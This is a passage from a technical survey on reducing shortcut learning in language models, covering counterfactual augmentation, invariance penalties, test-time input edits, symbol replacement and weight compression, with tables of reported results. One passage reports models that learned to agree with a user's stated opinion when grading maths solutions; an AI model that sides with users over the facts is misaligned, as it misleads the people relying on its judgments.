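For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise pairs from SNLI. The workers changed the hypothesis while keeping the premise, or the premise while keeping the hypothesis, and did so for each of the two labels the pair didn't have. Every original pair therefore came with four revised ones. Other workers checked the new labels. BERT's accuracy was:

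| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300, originals and revisions together | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Revising the premises makes the hypothesis less useful as a shortcut, because the same hypothesis now appears with several labels. Kaushik and colleagues measured this effect by training a neural network on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy on original pairs was 60.2% after training on 8,300 originals, but only 44.0% after training on the mixture of original and revised pairs.

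They also lowered BERT's score on original pairs by 4.3 points compared with training on the same number of originals, a larger drop than on film reviews. On revised hypotheses, training on 500,000 ordinary pairs worked better than training on the mixture. The experiment didn't include inference pairs from another source, so it can't show whether the gains extend beyond text written by the same workers.

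In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on a counterfactually augmented version of SNLI generalised no better than models trained on a similar number of ordinary examples. On some difficult test examples, the models trained on augmented data were less robust. They conclude that standard crowdsourcing is not an effective way to collect counterfactual training data for language understanding.

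Comparing equal numbers of examples is fair when people write the edits, since a revised pair may cost about as much as a new one. A developer can use the comparison to decide how to spend a fixed budget. It doesn't show whether edits help when they are added to all the originals, as in the last row of the film-review table, or when a program generates them at almost no cost.

### Why partial edits can backfire

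In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) explain the mixed results with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has *robust features* x_r, whose relationship with the label never changes, and *spurious features* x_s, whose relationship with it can change at test time:

$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

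The noise has variance 1 in every direction, and the vectors μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. The two kinds of feature are therefore equally predictive, so a least-squares model uses both, with weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. The invariant predictor would use weights μ_r/2 and zero.

An edit adds an *edit vector* to the features and flips the label. The best edit vector is −2yμ_r for the robust features and zero for the spurious ones, which shifts the robust features from one class centre towards the other by the full distance between them. Suppose μ_r = 1 and an example labelled +1 has a robust feature of 0.8 and a spurious feature of 1.3. Its edited copy has the values −1.2 and 1.3 and the label −1. When every example is paired with its edited copy, each spurious value occurs equally often with both labels, so the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label and least squares gives it no weight.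 Training on the pairs therefore recovers the invariant predictor, even if nobody knows which features are spurious.

Counterfactual editing works only if the editor changes all the robust features. Any feature the editor leaves unchanged occurs once with each label, so the model learns to ignore it, even if it is robust. Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a woman and her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes a contradiction. From these two examples alone, a model would learn to use the verb and ignore the number of children. It would then miss the contradiction if "two" were changed to "three".

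Partial edits can be worse than no edits, depending on how much of the robust signal they cover. Let a be the squared length of the part of μ_r that the editor changes, so a is 0 when the edits change none of the signal and 1 when they change all of it. Joshi and He measure a model's error as its mean squared difference from the invariant predictor, on data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Without edits, this error is 1/6. According to their Proposition 1, partial edits give a larger error whenever a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.768.

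That constant appears to be a mistake. The proof in their appendix treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated on the test data, but they are correlated, because both depend on the label. With the missing term restored, the error after partial edits is

$$\frac{1 - a}{2(1 + a)},$$

which exceeds 1/6 only when a is below 1/2. At a = 0.6, for example, the error is 0.125, so the edits help, although the published threshold says they should do harm.

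Accuracy gives the same threshold of 1/2. In this model, the accuracies on three kinds of test data are:

| Training data | Spurious link still holds | No spurious link | Spurious link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Originals and complete edits | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Originals and partial edits, a = 3/4 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Originals and partial edits, a = 1/4 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

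Training with counterfactual edits that cover a quarter of the signal is worse than training without edits when the spurious correlation disappears in the test set, but far better when it reverses. This may partly explain why published results disagree about whether counterfactual data helps.

### Tests by type of edit

Real text doesn't come with a list of robust features, so Joshi and He sorted the revisions by the kind of change. Lexical edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, phrase edits replace a short phrase, and the remaining types are insertions, deletions and changes to numbers or negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs together with 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on test examples of each type:

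| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| With lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| With insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| With phrase edits | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions improves accuracy on insertions but lowers it by 7 points on lexical edits and 14 points on negation. The linear model predicts this pattern. Training on phrase edits lowers accuracy on other edit types less, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence.

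Some of these losses disappeared when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples of pairs. Training on lexical edits then raised accuracy on insertions from 71.4% to 74.0%. Training on insertions still lowered accuracy, from 75.1% to 71.1% on lexical edits and from 66.8% to 57.8% on negation, although the negation test has only 80 examples.

Most of the harm also disappeared when edits made up a small part of a larger dataset. With 7,000 training examples, a tenth of them insertions, RoBERTa scored 80.4% on lexical edits, slightly above the 79.9% it reached when trained without any edits. The many unedited pairs apparently kept it using the features that the insertions left unchanged. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training with 683 lexical edits among 9,427 examples raised accuracy on all five types of edit in the test, by 2 to 12 points. Training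 with negation edits lowered accuracy slightly on two of the five.

Varied edits should help if narrow edits are the problem. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples while adding more types of edit, and accuracy on MNLI rose. Adding more edits from the same workers was less useful. On natural language inference, these edits beat an equal number of ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples, and above that the ordinary pairs were better. This is probably because each new ordinary pair can bring new robust features, while workers keep making the same few kinds of change.

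Repetitive edits can also strengthen a shortcut. In SNLI, most hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, and the workers' revisions increased this imbalance. Joshi and He tested the effect on MNLI examples that have a negation word in the hypothesis but aren't contradictions. RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training on the revisions and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs. On a separate test that adds "and false is not true" to hypotheses, it scored 49.6% and 57.5%, respectively.

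The revisions also made entailment more common among pairs in which the hypothesis repeats most of the premise. The evidence shows this change in the data but not an effect on models. Models scored under 10% on the HANS examples without entailment, with or without the revisions, so the test could hardly have shown a further decline.

### Why a few counterexamples can be enough

How much counterfactual data helps depends on a model's pre-training. Joshi and He found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI was almost the same whether it was trained on counterfactual revisions (60.2%) or ordinary pairs (59.7%). For RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, the revisions lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%.

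Most datasets contain a few examples that contradict the shortcut, such as a pair of sentences with high word overlap but no entailment. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) attributes the greater robustness of pre-trained models mainly to how well they generalise from those few examples. When such examples are scarce, pre-trained models do as badly as models without pre-training. Training on a related task at the same time improved robustness, and most of that gain also came from better use of the rare examples.

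Counterfactual data should therefore help a pre-trained model most when the original data contain hardly any counterexamples. If they already contain some, a strong model may have learned enough from them, and further edits mainly add regularities of their own. This would explain why counterfactual data hurt RoBERTa on MNLI. It is also consistent with the film review results, where mixing 1,700 revisions with 19,000 originals was enough to raise BERT's accuracy on revised reviews by almost 6 points.

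### When augmentation needs less data than reweighting

All these edits flip the label. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) instead change the suspected shortcut and keep the label. They want to identify medical conditions from clinical notes without relying on the writing style of the doctor or nurse who wrote them. Style predicts the condition because hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain doctors and nurses.

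The ideal training set would contain each patient's note as every caregiver would have written it, so that writing style would be unrelated to the condition. Feder and colleagues show that the best classifier for such data also has the highest worst-case accuracy across all possible changes in the link between caregivers and conditions.

A simpler way to break the link is *reweighting*, which edits nothing and makes rare combinations count for more in training. An example with label y and caregiver c gets the weight

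$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y, c)}.$$

In the earlier dataset of 2,000 texts, a formatting mark appears on 900 of the 1,000 texts in class 0 and on 100 of the 1,000 in class 1. The 1,800 texts with the usual combination (class 0 with the mark or class 1 without it) get a weight of 0.56. The other 200 get a weight of 5, so the result depends heavily on them. The effective sample size, a standard measure, is the number of texts divided by the average squared weight. That average is 2.8 here, so the weighted data are equivalent to about 720 equally weighted texts. If the mark appeared on 99% of class 0 and 1% of class 1, they would be equivalent to about 80.

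Augmentation keeps all 2,000 texts at full weight and adds a copy of each with the mark added or removed. Feder and colleagues derive upper limits on the error of augmentation and reweighting. In the limit for augmentation, the part due to chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of original texts. The copies don't count towards N because they add no new patients or opinions. With reweighting, this part also grows as the link between label and shortcut gets stronger.

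The paper's measure of that strength seems to be inverted. As printed, it cannot exceed the number of classes, but the average squared weight has no such limit. The advantage of augmentation under a strong link is therefore larger than the printed formula gives.

Unlike reweighting, augmentation has an error bound that includes the distance between the generated texts and those the other caregivers would have written, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that distance. Augmentation is therefore the better choice when the shortcut is strong, data are limited and the edits are good. Reweighting should do better when the edits are poor and data are plentiful. In a simulation with eight possible values of the shortcut, Feder and colleagues made the edits worse by moving the shortcut only part of the way to its new value. Under a strong correlation, augmentation still did better than the alternatives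 when the edits moved the shortcut about a fifth of the way on average.

Clinical notes are harder to edit than formatting marks. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A program that imitates her style might add invented readings to another patient's note. Feder and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing similar patients:

1. Take a patient whose progress note and discharge summary come from the same caregiver.
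2. Find a patient with similar medication and laboratory results who had the same first caregiver but a different one at discharge.
3. Represent the notes as vectors, and subtract the second patient's progress note from that patient's discharge summary.
4. Add the difference to the first patient's progress note. The result estimates the summary that the other caregiver would have written.

A medical version of BERT was trained on notes from MIMIC-III, a large database of hospital records, and tested on how well it found medical conditions in notes from outside that database. Averaged over five runs, the generated summaries raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of actual conditions that the model found) by more than 8. Reweighting helped less, as did generating additional notes with a language model without matching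 patients, although the latter was the only method to improve results on notes from the original source.

A second test used 1,755 restaurant reviews, selected so that mentioning food correlated with the rating. Accuracy was 64% with ordinary training on these reviews, 68% with reweighting, and 75% after a language model rewrote reviews to increase or reduce their mentions of food. Rewriting without the matching step lowered accuracy to 62%. On the data without the planted correlation, the matched rewrites lowered accuracy only from 85% to 84%.

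Besides a known shortcut, this approach needs suitable records for matching.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer language models make edits much cheaper, but the results remain mixed. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open models edit examples in six languages and used the edits to train a multilingual version of BERT. They tested it on ordinary examples and on counterfactual examples by people, which for inference came from the revisions that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. The results for English, after training on English alone, were:

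| Source of the added edits | Topics, ordinary test | Topics, human edits | Inference, ordinary test | Inference, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 68% | 68.7% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 82.8% | 82% | 69.9% | 26% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85.9% | 86% | 71.7% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 83.8% | 82% | 70.9% | 34% |

Augmentation raised accuracy on human edits by 14 to 18 points for topics but lowered it by 4 to 12 points for inference. Every score on human edits in the paper is an even number, which suggests that each test had only 50 examples. If so, the 4-point drop, from 38% to 34%, amounts to two examples. Accuracy on the ordinary inference test rose by 1 to 3 points. When Wang and colleagues trained on all six languages, translating the English edits into the other five, English inference instead gained 2 points on human edits and lost 1 to 2 on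 the ordinary test. These results are therefore fairly convincing evidence that augmentation helps with topics, but not that it harms inference.

Edit quality could explain why topic classification benefited more than inference. The English topic edits changed a classifier's prediction in 87% to 92% of cases, but the inference edits did so in only 43% to 51%. Wang and colleagues also found edits that repeated the original or were in the wrong language. Removing these from the inference data generated by Qwen2.5 raised accuracy on the ordinary test by 1.2 points in Spanish but only 0.2 in English, where such edits were rare. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to find subtler failures, such as an added "not" that left the true label unchanged.

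Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, checked their edits much more strictly. Their task is to judge the opinion about one thing, such as the screen in "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull". As with logical forms, where a model has to connect `argmax` with its own header, here it has to connect "dull" with the screen. A good edit reverses the opinion of the screen and leaves the battery alone. Their system rewrites only the relevant words, corrects the grammar, and rejects an edit if it changes another opinion, strays from the original meaning or contradicts itself, as in "The trackpad is poor and smooth".

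| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 87.2% | 62.8% |
| With edits from a word list | 86.8% | 64.1% |
| With edits from a prompted model | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| With edits that passed all the checks | 88.4% | 74.6% |

The edits that passed all the checks gave the largest gain on both tests. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because the prompted model rewrote whole sentences while the full system rewrote only the relevant words. The counterfactual test may also favour the full system, since that system generated the pairs for the paper's other robustness test.

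Rafiuddin and colleagues switched off individual checks to see how the edits changed. Without the check on other opinions, the share of edits that reversed the intended opinion rose from 92.4% to 94.1%, but the share that left the other opinions alone fell from 91.1% to 69.6%. An editor built only to flip the label will often change too much. The researchers did not train a classifier on the edits made with checks switched off, so their results do not show how much the checks contribute to robustness.

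### What this means for header replacement

Partial edits hurt classification because the whole label flips while the unedited features stay the same. Header replacement mostly avoids this because only one word of its output sentence changes. When "attendance" becomes "assist" in both the logical form and the sentence, `argmax` is still paired with "highest", so the edit does not train the model to ignore operators.

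The choice of adjective is an exception because it depends on the header as well as the operator. Suppose 80 of 100 forms apply `argmax` to numbers and have "highest" in their sentences, while the other 20 apply it to dates and have "latest". If the program replaced all these headers with arbitrary strings, the header would no longer help to predict the adjective, and a robust feature would look spurious. A model that trained only on the edited copies and had no other clue would do best to favour "highest" everywhere.

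The matching rule probably limits this harm. A sentence about "the latest game" seldom contains the word "date", so the program does not replace that header, and "latest" still corresponds to `argmax` over dates. Drawing replacements only from headers of the same data type would also help, since the program would then replace a date column only with another date column.

Wrong labels are a smaller worry, because the program makes the same substitution in the form and in the sentence. Reading a hundred copies would show how often the program replaces a word that only happens to match a header.

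Counterexamples, in which a familiar header appears in an unfamiliar place, also seem to be scarce in Logic2Text. GPT-2 and T5 may not need many if they generalise from rare examples as well as the models that Tu and colleagues studied. That would fit the small gains from using more than five copies per original. In that case, adding a moderate number of copies to the originals would be safer than training on copies alone, as the best T5 apparently did. The originals keep the natural wording, and in Joshi and He's experiments a large share of unedited examples removed most of the harm from narrow edits.

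On natural language inference, augmentation did worse than adding the same number of new examples, but that comparison matters less here because the copies take almost no effort to produce. It matters more whether T5 would improve as much from longer training on the original examples.

LCD could also show how far header replacement generalises. Scoring its examples with changed headers separately from those with changed operators would repeat Joshi and He's comparison of edit types, which they ran on inference. If a model learns to handle only the kind of change the copies contain, nearly all the improvement should be on the examples with changed headers.

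## Other interventions: invariance penalties, edits at test time and post-training

The attention mask changes the network, and header replacement changes the training data. Other methods change the training objective, the inputs to a model, or its weights and outputs after fine-tuning. The methods that change the objective or the inputs start from similar causal graphs, while those that change the weights or outputs do not use one. Depending on the method, the developer may have to know what the shortcut is, label it in every example, or have access to the model's weights.

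### Penalising dependence on the shortcut

Veitch and colleagues turned their independence conditions for counterfactually invariant predictors into penalties that a developer can add during training without writing counterfactual examples. The developer needs the label and the value of the unwanted feature Z for every training example, and must know enough about the origin of the data to choose the right condition.

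The penalties use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = E[k(a, a')] + E[k(b, b')] - 2E[k(a, b)].$$

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, b and b′ are independent draws from Q, and k measures similarity, from nearly 0 for distant values to 1 for equal ones. If P and Q are the same, a draw from one is on average as similar to a draw from the other as two draws from the same distribution are to each other, so the MMD is zero. When Y and Z have two values each, the penalties are

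$$\text{marginal} = \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big),$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big).$$

Training minimises the usual error plus λ times one of these penalties. The marginal penalty suits data in which the text causes the label and confounding links the label with Z. The conditional penalty suits data in which the label causes the text, or in which selection links the label with Z.

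In the numerical example with the formatting mark, the marginal penalty is the wrong choice because it penalizes even a model that uses only the content. A model can reduce this penalty by using less of the content, which lowers its accuracy. It can also raise its prediction whenever the mark is present, but then it still depends on the mark, in the opposite direction from the shortcut.

Both problems occurred when Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, BERT predicted whether a review was favourable. The researchers had added endings to common words, so "the" became "thexxxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyyy" in others. The endings matched the rating in only 30% of the training reviews, so a model could be right 70% of the time by predicting the opposite of the rating each ending stood for. With the conditional penalty, which is the right one here, swapping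 the endings changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels. The lowest figure with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to achieve invariance lowered accuracy.

In another experiment, BERT predicted whether a product belonged to the clothing category, and Z was the star rating. Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa, and measured how much the predictions changed. The conditional penalty reduced the change, but the marginal penalty increased it, as one would expect from a model that compensates for Z.

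When BERT predicted helpfulness votes instead, the marginal penalty was the right one and made the model most robust. Without a penalty, the model did worse than chance once the link between votes and sentiment had shifted far enough in the opposite direction. Models with the right penalty did somewhat worse on data like the training set, because they no longer used a correlation that still held there.

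On MNLI, with Z indicating whether the second sentence contained a negation word, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with little loss of overall accuracy. The marginal penalty didn't help. Here an independence condition works better than full invariance would. A model needs "not" to recognise many contradictions, so it shouldn't be invariant to the word. But a model that always gives the right label satisfies the conditional requirement, however much it uses "not".

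Veitch and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend their approach to tasks with structured outputs, and sentences have far more structure than a yes-or-no label. For Logic2Text, a developer could penalise changes in one number, such as the probability of "attendance" after "the highest". The changes would be measured between logical forms that apply `argmax` to the same header, with and without "attendance" elsewhere in the form. This would target the hockey error directly, but every other suspected pair of operator and header would need its own penalty.

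### Estimating a hidden confounder

A developer who can't name the confounder could try to infer it. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *De-Confounded Variational Encoder-Decoder for Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, do this for sentences about tables, including those in Logic2Text, without giving the model the logical forms. Their motivating example is an error by a system built on GPT-2, which wrote that an album "was released in the United States 2 time" when the table listed two releases in the United Kingdom. They suspect that the model wrote the more frequent of two similar names.

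Their model, DCVED, has a hidden variable z_c for the confounder and aims at the distribution under intervention,

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{z_c} P(y \mid x, z_c)\,P(z_c),$$

where x is the table and y the sentence. Ordinary prediction would weight each value of z_c by P(z_c | x) instead.

During training, one network estimates z_c from the reference sentence, and another generates the sentence from the table, z_c and a second hidden variable, z_m. A penalty keeps the estimates of z_c close to a fixed bell-shaped distribution that doesn't depend on the table. For a new table, the model draws z_c from that distribution.

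Chen, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that nothing so far makes z_c represent a confounder rather than, say, the writer's style. They therefore train z_c to predict the names that are in the table but not in the sentence, and z_m to predict the names the sentence uses. This requires both lists of names for every training example, but software can extract them, and the developer doesn't need to label the shortcut.

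The method scored higher on logical fidelity than earlier systems, both on Logic2Text and on a larger dataset. Some of that gain may come from the selector that picks the best of several candidate sentences. Chen, Tian and colleagues trained the selector partly on scores from a model that judges whether a table supports a sentence, and they used the same kind of score as one of their measures of fidelity.

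The causal graph is also doubtful. A confounder has to influence both the table and the sentence, but the tables came from Wikipedia before anyone wrote the descriptions, so the writers' preferences can't have influenced the tables. A common cause would have to be something like the subject matter, and it is unclear why unmentioned names should represent that. Training a model to distinguish the names it needs from similar ones may well be useful whether or not there is any confounding.

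### Averaging over edited inputs

A user of a finished model often can't retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the input instead. Their method needs a known shortcut, a list of its possible values, and an editor that can change the value and leave everything else alone. It makes one copy of the input for each value s, asks the model about every copy, and averages the answers:

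$$f_w(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\, p(\tau(x, s)).$$

Here τ(x, s) is the text x with its shortcut set to s, p is the model's probability for class 1, and the weights w_s add to one. The shortcut's original value doesn't affect the weighted average, provided that the weights don't depend on that value.

In the formatting example, the fitted model gave a text a probability of 0.23 with the mark and 0.96 without it, while the probability based on content alone is 0.73. The mean of the two predictions is 0.60, which gives the right class even when the text has the mark.

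It doesn't restore the right probability, however. For that, the weight of each copy has to be the share of training texts with the same content that had that value of the shortcut:

$$w_s^{*}(x) = P_{\text{train}}(S = s \mid \text{content of } x).$$

About 32% of training texts with this content carry the mark, so the weighted average is 0.32 × 0.23 + 0.68 × 0.96 = 0.73. Matton and colleagues prove that these weights give the best shortcut-invariant predictor if the label causes the text and if content and shortcut are independent within each class. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the edits are perfect.

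Averaging with fixed weights, such as one half each, still ranks texts correctly. As in the earlier calculation, the shortcut adds the same amount to the log-odds of every text, here −2.20 with the mark and +2.20 without it, so a text with stronger evidence for class 1 gets a higher prediction in every copy and a higher average. But the averages are too close together. Texts whose content supports predictions of 0.73 and 0.27 get averages of 0.60 and 0.40. If the mark were on 99% of class 0 and 1% of class 1, the averages would be 0.51 and 0.49.

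The best weights depend on the training data, which the user doesn't have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model gives to the text of each copy. This works only if the model's probabilities for whole texts reflect the same training data as its answers, and if the edits are equally fluent. They therefore use a batch of unlabelled inputs to check whether the shortcut has much effect, whether nearly all the weight falls on the same value every time, and whether the weights vary with the content as they should. If any check fails, the method uses equal weights.

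### Results on biographies and maths grading

Matton and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, they read a biography and decided whether its subject was an attorney or a paralegal. In the fine-tuning data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. In the other, they judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a final sentence giving the user's opinion. The main tests reversed both correlations.

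The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random example of class 1 above a random example of class 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower values mean the model ranks most such pairs in the wrong order.

| Task and training | No edits | Equal weights | Weights from text probabilities | Fine-tuning on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, trained on whole texts | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
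| Occupation, trained on answers only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 |
| Maths, trained on whole texts | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Maths, trained on answers only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | – |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | – |

For occupations, editing the input was nearly as good as retraining on balanced data. The weights from text probabilities helped when fine-tuning had covered the whole text, but hurt when it had covered only the answers. This fits the theory, since a model that never trained on the biographies can't be expected to give them the right probabilities. The checks led to equal weights in those cases.

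Even without fine-tuning, the models ranked maths solutions almost completely backwards when the user's opinion was usually wrong, so they had evidently already learned to agree with the user. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609, compared with 0.552 for the best earlier test-time method. A score of 0.609 is still poor, because removing a shortcut doesn't teach a model to check mathematics.

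A model can have a good AUROC and still use a bad threshold. After fine-tuning on whole texts, averaging with equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.700 on maths but an accuracy of only 52%, probably because of how opinions were distributed in the training data. Of the incorrect solutions, 95% came with "I think this solution is incorrect", and 95% of the correct ones came with either "correct" or "unsure". "Unsure" is therefore not a neutral value here, and two of the three copies push the model towards "correct". By the formula for fixed weights, a perfectly fitted model would accept any solution that its content made more than about 13% likely to be right.

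The biography results may somewhat overstate how well editing at test time works. Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus, a large model from Anthropic, both to make those edits and to build the reversed test set. By their counts, at least 456 of the test set's 582 biographies had already been edited. They also kept only those paralegals whose biographies Claude could rewrite for both genders. Biographies from ordinary use would include some that are harder to edit.

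Like other remedies, the edits reduce performance when the correlation still holds. On biographies with the same link between gender and occupation as the training data, the edits lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.921. Where gender and occupation were unrelated, a fairer test than complete reversal, they raised it from 0.747 to 0.924.

The method can't change the headers in Logic2Text and average the outputs, because applying `argmax` to a different header should produce a different sentence, and two sentences about different games can't be sensibly averaged. A user could instead replace the headers with placeholders, let the model write one sentence, and put the original headers back.

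### Replacing names with symbols

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) applies this approach to reasoning problems. In its causal graph, a question has two parents, its logical structure and the events it mentions, and only the structure determines the answer. But a model may have learned in pre-training to associate certain events with certain answers.

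Their method splits the prediction into two steps. In *event estimation*, GPT-4o-mini finds the events in a question and replaces them with placeholders, guided by two or three human-annotated examples. In *event intervention*, software assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder, so "Husbands set the alarm" might become "B = 1". A smaller model then learns from the rewritten questions, and every new question is rewritten the same way before it reaches the model.

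Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, a set of logical deductions. They tested it on questions that agree with common sense, on versions with events swapped so that they contradict it, and on versions with random strings for names. The accuracies for models that give only the answer were:

| Training data | Common sense | Against common sense | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
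| 100 ordinary questions | 99.75% | 61.50% | 71.25% |
| 100 questions with symbols | 89.00% | 83.75% | 88.75% |
| 90% of the dataset, ordinary | 100.00% | 58.00% | 77.25% |
| 90% of the dataset, with symbols | 99.25% | 91.50% | 95.50% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on far more data did not improve accuracy on questions that contradict common sense, which is what one would expect if correlations cause the problem rather than a shortage of examples. With symbols, accuracy on those questions was 22 points higher after 100 examples and 33 points higher with nearly the full dataset.

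Gui and Ji write that the rewriting lowers accuracy on common-sense questions by no more than 3%, but in their own results accuracy fell by almost 11 points with 100 training examples. The rewriting may introduce errors, or the model may need more examples to learn the symbols. The second explanation is more likely, because the drop nearly disappeared with the full dataset.

On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, the gain didn't depend on whether a question contradicted common sense. After training on 100 examples with written reasoning, the model with symbols was 7 to 9 points more accurate on all three kinds of question. Simplifying the input could by itself produce such a gain, so the CLadder results are weaker evidence about shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini also rewrites the test questions, and any comparison with larger models should account for that help.

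Written reasoning by itself raised GPT-4o's accuracy on PrOntoQA questions that contradict common sense from 67.00% to 80.25%. Gui and Ji compare the reasoning to the middle variable in the front-door criterion, but point out that it doesn't meet the criterion's conditions. The model can still read the original question when it answers, so the events can influence the answer directly.

Replacing headers with random strings uses the same idea, but Liu and colleagues do this only in some training examples. Their model gets real headers at test time, so it can still rely on the phrase "the highest attendance". Gui and Ji's model never gets a real name, so an association with that name can't affect its answer.

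Applied to the edited hockey form, their method would give the model something like this:

`eq { hop { argmax { all_rows ; A } ; B } ; 15081 } = true`

A model could write "the game with the highest A had a B of 15081", and software could restore the headers. The result, "the game with the highest date had an attendance of 15081", identifies the right game but uses the wrong adjective, because the model can't choose "latest" without knowing that A is a date. Symbols that show the data type, such as TIME_A and NUMBER_B, would probably solve this. They would be easy to produce, since a parser can find every header in a logical form without a language model.

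### Compressing the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, remove part of what a model learned in fine-tuning. They subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, and split the difference for each weight matrix into simple components, in order of size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

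This is the singular value decomposition. Each component maps one input direction (v_i) to one output direction (u_i), scaled by σ_i. They keep only the largest components and add their sum back to the original weights. They hypothesize that fine-tuning stores the task mostly in the large components and shortcuts mostly in the small ones.

They tried this on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification datasets, including MNLI and CivilComments. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, they could shrink the gap by 23% to 68% while losing less than two points of accuracy, usually by keeping 5% to 20% of the components. They mention a fivefold reduction in their abstract, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.

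Sun and Troitskii call the method label-free. The compression needs no labels, but they chose how many components to keep by measuring the gap, which requires labelled examples with and without the shortcut. The method also needs both sets of weights.

Discarding small components worked better than discarding large or random ones, so it matters which components are discarded. It is less clear that the small ones contain the shortcut, because any compression moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it hadn't yet learned the dataset's shortcuts. The most extreme example is an additional experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on film reviews where a marker identified every negative review. The model was then right only 51% of the time on a test where the marker was unrelated to sentiment. Keeping 5% of the components raised this to 87%, almost the same as the 88% it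 scored before fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii accept that a partial return to the original model may also explain some of their main results. Shrinking all the components by the same factor would be a good control.

Returning to the original model helps only if that model can already do the task. The instruction-tuned models in these experiments could classify reviews before fine-tuning, but GPT-2 can't turn a logical form into a sentence without fine-tuning.

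### Steering single predictions

*Activation steering* also leaves the weights unchanged, but alters the model's internal activations while it runs. One version, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference in activations between pairs of contrasting prompts and adds it at one layer. FairSteer adds a correction only when a trained classifier detects bias. Both need contrasting examples for a known feature.

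Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, wanted a method that works without knowing the feature. They ask a model whether a hospital patient has a certain disease and read off, at each layer, how strongly it prefers "Yes" to "No". They then compare an early layer with the last one:

- If both prefer the same answer and the preference has grown enough, the method reinforces it.
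- If both prefer "Yes" but the preference has hardly grown, the method pushes towards "No".
- In all other cases, it leaves the prediction alone.

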